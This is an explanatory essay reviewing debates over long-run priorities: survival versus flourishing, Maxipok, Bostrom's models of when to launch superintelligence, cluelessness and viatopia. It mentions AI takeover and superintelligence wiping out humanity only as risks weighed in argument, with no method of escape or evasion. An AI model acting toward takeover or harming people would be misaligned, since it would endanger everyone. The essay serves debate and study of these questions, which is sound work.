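The government would be worth having if it removed a risk greater than 5%. More importantly, the example counts the risk for only this century but the loss of freedom for all time. If terrorists posed a 1% risk in every century and nothing else could stop them, the cumulative risk would pass 5% within six centuries, and the government would be the better choice. Also, if the government collapsed after a thousand years and civilisation then recovered fully, the loss would be trivial over a million years. So the example is a counterexample to Maxipok only if the danger is temporary and political arrangements can last.

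### Are futures all or nothing?

Bostrom has suggested a reason such cases might be rare. In his 2013 reply to Beckstead, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously.

*Beyond Existential Risk* states this precisely as an assumption called Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, almost all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with little or no value and one with some high value, and nothing we do can produce a future outside them. If that is true, and differences within each cluster are small, people can do little to improve the long run except move probability from the bad cluster to the good one.

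Someone might believe in Dichotomy because they expect every decent civilisation to converge on the best course, but the doubts about reflection and motivation make that hard to rely on. Or they might believe in it because they think value has an upper limit. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that today's world isn't already close, or a long future would add little. Even then, an upper limit wouldn't stop bad futures from varying in how far their value falls below zero.

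A third reason is the idea that the best use of resources is at least a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. Futures would then be either devoted to that use or nearly worthless by comparison. To assess this idea, we need to compare the best use with the uses people are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi warn against defending it on the grounds that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, since almost all arrangements are also not cars, yet General Motors still makes cars.

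The evidence about experience points both ways, and MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic. Some people describe moments of joy worth years of ordinary life. But how bright or loud something seems grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure works similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best possible experience and then the rest of the ten years in a state no better than unconsciousness. If the best possible experience were well over a thousand times better than those moments, the three days should win easily. Few people would find that obvious, though they may be unable to imagine what they would be turning down.

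They put more weight on two general arguments against Dichotomy. One is that different groups may divide the resources of space. Even if only one use of resources is worth much, the groups that want it might control 3%, 40% or all of the galaxies, and the value of the future would vary accordingly. People could also affect those shares, for example by giving better moral views slightly more representation when settlement begins.

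This argument works best if there are few groups. Suppose a million groups each have an independent 10% chance of using their share well. The total share used well would almost certainly be within 0.1 percentage points of 10%, so the futures in which we survive would form a tight cluster after all. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the cluster. If better education or fairer rules of settlement raised each group's chance to 11%, the cluster would shift, and the future would be a tenth more valuable without any change in the risk of catastrophe.

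The other argument is that we should be very unsure whether Dichotomy holds. If we average an all-or-nothing distribution with an evenly spread one, half the probability ends up in the middle. One reply is that far more might be at stake if Dichotomy is true, so it should dominate our decisions even if it is unlikely. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If a view on which the best use is a thousand times better than others outweighs a more moderate view, then a view on which it is a hundred thousand times better should outweigh the thousand-times view, unless we think it at least a hundred times less likely. We know too little to be that confident, and the same reasoning would then favour views on which the best use is ten billion times better, or more.

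If there is a 50% chance that Dichotomy is true, and the stakes are similar either way, work on improving the future loses about half its expected value. That would reduce a 36-fold advantage to 18-fold. Many people doubt whether anyone can do this work at all, and those doubts would reduce the advantage by more.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

A permanent dictatorship that wastes most of the universe may well be a permanent and drastic loss of potential, even though humanity survives. If most bad forms of lock-in would leave humanity with less than a tenth of what it could have had, then a follower of Maxipok already has reason to prevent them.

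Forethought uses a far lower threshold. It counts an event as a catastrophe only if the event almost guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a future locked in at 1% still counts as one in which we survived. The choice of threshold greatly affects the ratio. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, of which 20 are worth nothing, 70 are worth 0.02 and 10 are worth 0.66.

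| What counts as a catastrophe | Surviving | Flourishing | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value near zero | 0.8 | 0.1 | Flourishing, 36 times |
| Any value below 0.1, treated as zero | 0.1 | 0.66 | Surviving, about 17 times |

The futures are the same in both rows, so a donor can't use the ratio alone to decide which projects to fund.

Part of the dispute is still real. Nobody would call a 5% loss drastic, so no reasonable definition makes the world government an existential catastrophe. The broad definition also changes how someone would act on Maxipok, because it makes constitutions, space law and the values of AI systems central to existential risk, alongside pandemics and misaligned AI.

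Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, which a single counterexample doesn't refute. We should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi would replace it with "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur." Their rule is better aimed at what they care about, but it is harder to follow. Rival governments can agree that they don't want everyone to die, but are much less likely to agree on which institutions should become permanent.

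### Can anyone improve the long-run future?

MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his view. In Forethought's introduction to the series, he says this objection is why he isn't confident that Flourishing is a higher priority than Surviving, and he claims only that the two are roughly similar in priority.

The fuller case in Forethought's companion essay compares problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring), a framework common among effective altruists. The essay's rough guesses are that Flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than Surviving, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, as the essay suggests, Flourishing should be about 100 times as important to work on. The essay's conclusion is rightly far more modest, because all three numbers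 are guesses, and the result would favour Surviving if improving the future turned out to be, say, a hundred thousand times harder.

There are several reasons to expect it to be hard:

- People already want to stay alive, so a campaign against pandemics has only to show them the danger. A campaign for the rights of digital minds would have to persuade people to care about something new, perhaps against their own interests.
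- One company or country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on AI alignment. Rules for space or for digital minds usually need governments to agree.
- Some of the decisions come late in an intelligence explosion, when much more capable AI could work on them and today's plans may be out of date.
- New fields take years to develop. Forethought thinks this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

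Forethought replies mainly by pointing to the history of work on AI takeover. A decade earlier, people who worried about takeover had almost nowhere to work and few projects to fund, and MacAskill doubted that much could be done. Dozens of organisations now work on the problem. He expects early research to make other problems easier to work on in the same way. People can also start on small versions of these problems, such as deciding which values today's AI models should have or who may mine asteroids.

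The history shows that people in a neglected field can learn to use money and talent. It is weaker evidence that their work has reduced the danger, which is what tractability should measure. Success would be even harder to recognise for work on Flourishing, because nobody can check this century whether a law about asteroids made the next million years better.

The claim about neglectedness has problems too. The US government values each life saved at around $10 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Forethought calculates from this figure that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. MacAskill expects some of this willingness to pay to become actual spending as the dangers become clearer, while almost nobody will pay to improve the use of distant galaxies.

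MacAskill had already made this argument in an online discussion in March 2025, Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. Tremlett, who organised it, objected that officials use the $10 million figure to choose between small safety measures, so it can't be used to infer what a country would pay to avoid extinction. Christopher Clay thought the figure reflected a government's wish to avoid blame rather than public sentiment. Tyler John, an invited guest, questioned whether improving the future is neglected in the relevant sense. He described changes to the long-run trajectory, somewhat cynically, as power grabs by people with particular values. He argued that plenty of powerful people already compete for control, so a newcomer faces opponents as well as indifference. John thought the neglected opportunities were those that wouldn't shift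 power until far in the future.

Survival also seems more urgent, because extinction is permanent, while people who survive can improve their society later. At Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen raised the worry that changes to values and institutions fade over time, and asked MacAskill whether his case depended on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

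Their exchange shows that the argument from urgency depends on how long values and institutions can still change. If they stay open to change for centuries, it makes sense to secure survival first and leave improvements to wiser successors. But the chance to improve the future could disappear as early as the chance to protect it if a few years around an intelligence explosion could lock them in permanently.

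### Which world gets saved

Trammell (2018) argues in *Which World Gets Saved* that the worlds we save from destroying themselves may have worse futures than a typical world. He imagines that we don't know whether human violence will keep declining or whether people will always return to war and torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, but a nuclear war is more likely in the violent one, so people who prevent nuclear wars mostly save violent worlds. If those worlds have bad enough futures, saving them could even do harm.

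Forethought gives an example with numbers. The world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average Flourishing is 10%. Now suppose that a catastrophe was coming and you stopped it. The probability that you live in the badly run world is

0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%,

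so the future you saved has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe did only about a fifth as much good as the average suggested.

How much this matters depends on what causes the danger. Readers of Trammell's post pointed out that a nuclear war could start by accident, in which case it would be weaker evidence of how violent people are. Trammell agreed that this might leave little difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids. The correlation can also run the other way. If it takes surprisingly little computing power to produce intelligence, AI may be harder to control, but the same computers could support a much more valuable civilisation. Forethought mentions this case and thinks it is probably the weaker effect.

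Lukas Gloor, commenting on Trammell's post in 2022, said that he often used this kind of reasoning to compare projects but wasn't sure it had ever led him to a useful conclusion. The criticism is fair because estimating how good a world would be after a narrow escape is harder than estimating the risk itself. The argument is most useful for choosing between ways of reducing risk. Trammell noted that encouraging people to care about more kinds of beings might prevent wars in the long run, but mainly in worlds where it had already made people better.

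### The 2025 debate week

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum debated the statement that extra work on reducing the chance of our extinction is better than extra work on increasing the value of futures where we survive (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*). Users could place their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and add a comment (Tremlett, *Announcing*, 2025). *Best of*, a collection of highlights from the week, shows the final vote as an image and gives no totals.

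In the comments in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Buck Shlegeris thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett also doubted that it was tractable, and felt uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure it exists. Plans that people would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad to him now, whereas most moral views support preventing extinction.

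On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that everyone has reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user replied that nearly every political movement is trying to improve the future. Shiller answered that most of these movements assume the world will keep working much as it has for the past 50 years.

Some of the disagreement came from population ethics. Michael St Jules doesn't think creating additional happy people makes the world better, but does think we should help whoever will exist. On that view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die, while improving the future could benefit vastly more. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that his argument was weaker for people with similar views. He estimated that the six billion people then alive would each lose about 40 years of life in an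 extinction, a loss roughly comparable to those from poverty and disease. He thought such people might also want faster technological progress, in the hope of living long enough to benefit from it.

Even a full count of the votes would be hard to interpret. The organisers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI, so an AI killing every human and building its own civilisation wouldn't necessarily count as extinction. According to the EA Forum's page for the week, the definition put most AI safety work on the side of improving the future, the opposite of how people usually describe it. William Kiely wrote in Tremlett's thread that he had ignored the definition and voted on the ordinary meaning.

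Estimates of the risk also varied widely with the definition. At Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century at well under 1%. MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for reaching a point after which intelligent life on Earth would eventually die out and never return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gave about 90% if there were no global moratorium, because he expected superintelligence to wipe out the biosphere and didn't think the AI left behind would matter morally.

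A forum user called jackva thought that weighing catastrophe prevention against improving the futures where we survive might be counterproductive, because few projects clearly serve only one of these goals, and public talk of trading extinction against other losses could drive away potential allies. Owen Cotton-Barratt likewise thought that much of the work people do affects both. For instance, a treaty that prevented a war between nuclear powers would make extinction less likely and also prevent a winner from dictating terms to everyone else.

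## What other aims have been proposed for the long run?

Most arguments about surviving and flourishing assume that we should make the long-run future as valuable as possible in expectation. People can reject utilitarianism and still end up with that goal because, as MacAskill and Assadi point out in *Beyond Existential Risk*, many other moral views also lead to strong longtermism, including some that are averse to risk. People who want a different aim have to make different assumptions about what counts as success, whose interests matter, or how much we can predict.

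### A future that is good enough

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets some standard instead of searching for the best one. The philosopher Michael Slote applied this idea to morality in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), arguing that an act can be right if its results are good enough. In one of his examples, a hotel manager gives a stranded family a free cabin that suits them without checking whether a better one is empty, and it would be odd to say that she acted wrongly.

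A satisficer can accept that common-sense utopia achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible and still think nobody has a duty to aim higher.

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), the philosopher Ben Bradley objects that such views let people prevent good outcomes on purpose. If only the result matters, the manager may also move the family out of a better cabin, as long as the new one is adequate. A government could deliberately ruin the chance of a near-best future without doing wrong, provided what remained was good enough. Satisficers can reply that failing to add a benefit is different from taking one away, but then they no longer judge acts only by their results.

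On MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful. Suppose a satisficer's standard is 0.3, and they can choose either this gamble, where the near-best future is worth 1, or a guaranteed future worth exactly 0.3. Whether they should refuse the gamble depends on what has to be good enough.

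- If the standard applies to expected value, the gamble's 0.6 passes too, so the satisficer may take it.
- If the aim is to maximise the chance of a good enough outcome, the satisficer should refuse, because the gamble fails 40% of the time.

The second rule resembles Maxipok with a higher bar, and it can sacrifice a lot of expected value. Suppose one option gives a 51% chance of a future worth 0.3, another gives a 50% chance of a future worth 1, and both otherwise lead to extinction. The rule favors the first option, which reduces the risk of extinction by one percentage point but has less than a third of the expected value.

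People can also refuse the gamble without being satisficers. They may think the guaranteed future is worth more than 0.6, or that nobody may impose such a risk on others. They may be averse to risk, but risk aversion doesn't always favour survival. Richard Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers someone who prefers 30 units of value for certain to a 50% chance of 100. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows this preference by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. If, for example, we square the probability of the better outcome, the gamble is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, which is less than 30.

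Now suppose that survival has a 70% chance of leading to a happy future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −100. The expected value is 40, but with the same squaring, the value is −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2, slightly worse than extinction. Pettigrew argues that sufficiently risk-averse longtermists should therefore prefer to hasten extinction. Someone who refuses the 60–40 gamble out of caution has to explain why the same caution doesn't commit them to that conclusion.

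### Preventing the worst futures first

Suffering-focused writers think preventing a miserable future should come first. The Center on Long-Term Risk researches "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

The philosophical case for this priority doesn't have to assume that happiness is worthless. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on his paper *The Weight of Suffering*, which contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

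1. Some number of lives in extreme agony is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many happy lives we add to the world, the addition makes things worse if enough of these mildly bad lives come with them.
3. If we replace the mildly bad lives with the agonised ones, the result is worse still.
4. So no number of happy lives can make up for those lives of agony.

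Anyone who simply adds up wellbeing will reject the first step, because on that view enough small harms outweigh any agony. But many people find it hard to believe that a vast number of slightly bad lives could be worse than a world of torture.

The usual objection to giving suffering absolute priority is that it seems to imply that we should destroy the world. The philosopher R. N. Smart made this point in 1958, imagining a ruler who could kill everyone painlessly and so prevent all future suffering. Simon Knutsson, a defender of suffering-focused views, replies that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it implies that killing everyone would be right if happier beings would replace them. His reply shows that both views need some limit on what people may do to improve the world, but it doesn't make an empty world seem better than a flourishing one.

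MacAskill takes an intermediate position. He tentatively estimates that bads deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, a range that reflects his uncertainty about which moral view is right. If part of a civilisation's resources creates suffering and the rest creates equally intense happiness, then at a weight of 4 the future is good on balance as long as less than 20% of the resources create suffering. At a weight of 10, the limit is about 9%.

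He still suspects that working towards the best futures is generally the higher priority, mainly because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something bad. Suppose a civilisation would use 1% of its resources in ways that create suffering, use 9% well, and waste the other 90%. If suffering has a weight of 10, halving it gains 0.05, while putting half of the wasted resources to good use gains 0.45. Halving the suffering would gain more only if its weight were above 90, or if more than 1% of resources went towards creating it.

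MacAskill's other reason is that work that reliably reduces s-risks is hard to find, which has led many people in the field to conclude that they are "clueless". This reason is less convincing, because he thinks tractability is also the strongest objection to his own project. He says he is far from certain of the ranking.

Vinding suggests saving money and building a movement that can act once people know more. He favours improving values and institutions over shaping a single dominant AI, partly because people would have to identify that AI in advance and could easily choose the wrong one. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied how to prevent conflict, including threats, between AI systems. People who aim for a near-best future also have reason to support that work, because threats could ruin the trades they rely on.

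### Counting the people alive now

Some people care mainly about those who already exist, most of whom will die within decades if nothing changes. Bostrom observed in 2003 that people with this "person-affecting" view might want faster technological progress.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns that remark into a series of models. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The simplest model offers a choice between launching it now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

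(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People could also wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. Each year of waiting costs the average person about a 2.5% chance of dying first. Suppose the risk is 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. After one year, the chance of a successful launch has risen from 80% to 82%, an improvement of 2.5%, so the cost and the benefit roughly cancel. In general, Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

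(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The table gives the best waiting times for different starting risks.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
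|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31 in the top right cell, but a reader found that this was a misprint.)

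Waits are mostly short, but the risk at launch can be enormous. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best policy in the model is to launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

The best time to launch also depends on how people value their later years. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. If people discount future years by 3% annually, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch immediately.

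In later models, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building and deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is available now, and research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. If most people stopped dying of old age in the meantime, the best pause for a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, because fewer people would die during the wait.

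In many scenarios, reaching AGI sooner is also better because the fast phase of research starts earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving them priority shortens the wait. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could push development into military programmes or become permanent, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

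### Objections to Bostrom's model

When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared in February 2026, critics objected mainly to what it leaves out. In the comments on the forum version, Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka thought that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. He also complained that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the assumption behind them. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments give little weight to people in the distant future.

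In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that Bostrom can't avoid responsibility in this way, because he chose to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later. Häggström would also require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper.

One commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. The commenter assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect those generations, and that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. People would then wait 11 years before launch instead of 8 months. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. So even a small concern for future people undermines the case for hurrying.

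The difference is greater for someone who cares only about whether civilisation survives. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching against the other existential risks civilisation faces while it waits. If those risks are 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 29 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1%. Binder was surprised that risks of a few percent could easily be worth taking even for humanity as a whole, and added that selfish actors would accept higher risks.

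Other readers questioned whether superintelligence is the only way to save people alive today, since cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) or ordinary medical research might do so with less danger. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer, but he expected few people to use cryonics and noted that longevity research had been slow. Another commenter worried that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models can't represent that danger because they include no outcome worse than death, although it would affect people alive today.

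### Not knowing what our actions will do

The most radical challenge is that we can't predict long-run effects well enough to aim at anything. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants, a hundred generations later, include Adolf Hitler. Almost any act changes who meets whom and which children they have, so its unforeseen effects soon outnumber the foreseen ones.

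Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) separates an easy form of this problem from a hard one. In the easy form, helping someone across the road might cause or prevent the birth of a future tyrant, but you have no reason to think one more likely than the other. The possibilities cancel out, so you can act on the effects you foresee. In the hard form, there are real reasons on both sides. For example, saving children from malaria may change the size of the population, which could have good or bad effects on economic growth, the environment and political stability. These reasons are too complicated to weigh precisely, and they may not cancel out.

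One response is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose a reform will make the future better or worse by 1 unit, and the evidence supports any probability of success between 40% and 60%. Its expected value then ranges from −0.2 to +0.2. Under a rule called maximality, you may choose any option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so you may support the reform or reject it. Even if the reform also brings a certain benefit of 0.01, the range only shifts to between −0.19 and +0.21, and both choices are still permissible.

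In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen applies this to charity, arguing that a longtermist who accepts maximality may have no grounds for saying that people should fund malaria protection rather than grant the wishes of sick children. Aid to people today has long-run effects too, so cluelessness isn't a reason to switch from the far future to the near future. Anyone who wants to ignore those effects needs a separate argument.

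Preventing extinction has a clearer direct result than changing values does. A programme that deflects asteroids probably does make extinction less likely, whereas a campaign to change a society's values could easily have the opposite of its intended effect. But whether we should support the asteroid programme also depends on whether survival is good. If every reasonable estimate puts the value of a future in which we survive between 0.02 and 0.2, the programme is worth supporting. If the estimates run from −0.1 to 0.2, maximality permits us to support it or not.

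The second range is defensible, since a small chance of a terrible future can cancel the value of the others. Cluelessness is therefore a weaker objection to preventing extinction than to changing values only for people who are confident that survival is good on balance. Even they may be clueless about AI, because alignment research could prevent a takeover but could also make AI more useful to companies and so bring dangerous systems sooner.

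Someone can avoid these conclusions by using a single best guess for every probability, as standard decision theory requires. One option then almost always ranks highest, but the ranking may depend on a guess that nobody could justify over a slightly different one. A more modest reply is to protect survival and leave the choice to better-informed successors. This works only if they want to find out which futures are good and can still change course once they know.

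## Can one aim at a good future without knowing what it looks like?

Instead of leaving the choice to successors, people could decide now what the best future is and try to build it. If near-best futures are as narrow a target as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, a plan drawn up today will probably miss. Suppose there are ten blueprints, all equally likely to be right, with the right one worth 1 and each of the others 0.01. Picking one now has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11. If successors have a 30% chance of finding the right one and following it, leaving the choice to them has an expected value of about 0.31. Waiting is worse only if successors would do worse than a random pick, which could happen if someone with bad values took power in the meantime.

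Blueprints for an ideal society also have a bad history. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill admits that talk of better futures can seem "creepily Utopian", and that some utopian movements of the twentieth century did extraordinary harm. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, which tried to hurry China into communism by moving its peasants into huge communes. The famine that followed killed tens of millions.

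The philosopher Karl Popper explained in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) why such projects tend to go wrong. Rebuilding a whole society takes concentrated power, and people with that much power hear few complaints. They also change everything at once, so they can't tell which change did the damage. On this account, the power needed to carry out a blueprint is as dangerous as the errors in it, so a vaguer goal isn't safe either if reaching it takes the same power.

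### Viatopia

MacAskill instead proposes aiming for viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

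MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society needs starts from John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society's equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help people steer toward a good future. People would keep many futures possible and be able and willing to reflect on their values. Over time they would come to accept better arguments, and they would make decisions that let people with different values get as much as possible of what they want. All this would have to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

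Popper's remedy was "piecemeal engineering", fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. The futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar outlook "protopianism". MacAskill thinks this approach isn't enough for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once and people will have to rank them. For example, they would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone who fixes only visible problems might choose the cures and accept too much long-term risk.

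MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the questions behind viatopia matter more than his current answers. Those questions include how widely to distribute power, whether to give any to AIs or future generations, when to make the biggest decisions, and whether to make them by voting, auction or some other method. He wants power widely distributed, which is controversial because many people who worry about existential risk would like a few actors, or even one, to guide the world through the dangerous period. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and face little of the disagreement that might correct them.

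### Does the idea give any guidance?

Wiblin asked whether viatopia was vacuous, since it seems to mean only that we should get somewhere from which we can reach a good future. MacAskill accepted that it is a framework for organising thought, but said it does rule out some options. For example, it counts against building a superintelligence that pursues classical utilitarianism and handing the world over to it, however confident its makers are in the theory.

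The formal definition is more demanding than the image of higher ground suggests, because it requires a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. In MacAskill's illustrative figures, our society's expected value is 0.08, where the best feasible future is 1, so it would have to rise about sixfold. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it by far less.

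Aiming for a threshold can also favour bad gambles. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a well-meaning group that could seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 0.5. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce one worth 0.45. If a failed coup leaves nothing of value, the coup has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, less than a quarter of the value of keeping democracy, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. The obvious fix is to maximise expected value and treat the 50% line as a label, as with the satisficer's threshold. "Viatopia" would then describe a society that scores well, but it would no longer be a guide to choosing between gambles.

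It may still help with a particular decision, such as whether to let people make early claims on other star systems. Forethought considers this decision crucial because nearly all the resources anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system. MacAskill's list of features gives reasons both for and against allowing such claims. Secure claims would encourage trade and might prevent a war over territory, but they would also close off other ways of using space.

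People aiming for viatopia should refuse to recognise permanent claims to star systems for now, unless refusing would leave the stars to whoever ignored the rule. A century's delay would lose almost nothing if civilisation could last for billions of years, whereas a permanent claim by the wrong owner could waste a star system for good. A utopian would ask straight away which owners have the right values. A protopian might see no problem, because claiming an empty star system hurts nobody alive.

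Goldstein and Salib are much less worried about early claims, even on a first-come basis. They argue that the first owners won't necessarily keep what they claim, because trade moves resources to whoever can make the best use of them. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. However, Standard Oil was within reach of the government that broke it up. If star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, nobody may be able to do the same to an owner many light years away. The idea of viatopia can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about whether people could undo the claims later.

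### Earlier proposals

Ord and MacAskill had already promoted a more specific idea, the "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what the best future would be before doing anything irreversible. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that if past societies had settled space without such a period, they would have taken their moral errors with them, including slavery, and that it would be surprising if ours were the first society without any. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes Ord suggesting that the reflection last centuries or more, Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million.

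In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who understood Fred would give him box B. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive and act where those wishes agreed. It would need less agreement to refrain from an action than to take one.

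The proposal needs enough agreement to act on, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison with a random walk gives reason to doubt that there would be enough. Goldstein and Salib raise a different problem for any plan to let AI do the reflecting. An AI might do millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour and reach conclusions that almost nobody accepts. The plan is illiberal if people have to obey those conclusions, but if the AI may only argue for them, it might change very little.

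Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technologies, starts from bargaining instead. An outcome is Pareto-preferred if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, and a "paretotopia" is a future that would be much better for everyone. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. Fighting over them would look foolish, because cooperation would be a safer way to become far richer.

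The reasoning is easiest to see with two rivals who have equal resources and value every doubling equally. If they split a thousandfold increase evenly, each gains about ten doublings, and taking the other's half would add only one more. If the loser of a fight would keep what they have today, fighting makes sense only for someone with more than a 91% chance of winning (10 ÷ 11). But someone who values each extra galaxy as much as the last needs only about a 50% chance. The argument is therefore weakest for the people whom Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to compete hardest for space. In a 2024 article with the same title, Drexler adds that the prospect changes incentives only if people understand it in advance.

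In *Beyond Maxipok*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), now a researcher at Forethought, argues for aiming at "good reflective governance", a process that reliably makes good decisions and has no end date. He reasons that a great future must come from such a process because it requires many decisions to go right, which almost never happens by chance. The process would tend to last, because people who govern wisely will take care to hand over to successors who are at least as wise. Extinction also lasts, so people have two aims, to avoid extinction and to reach good reflective governance.

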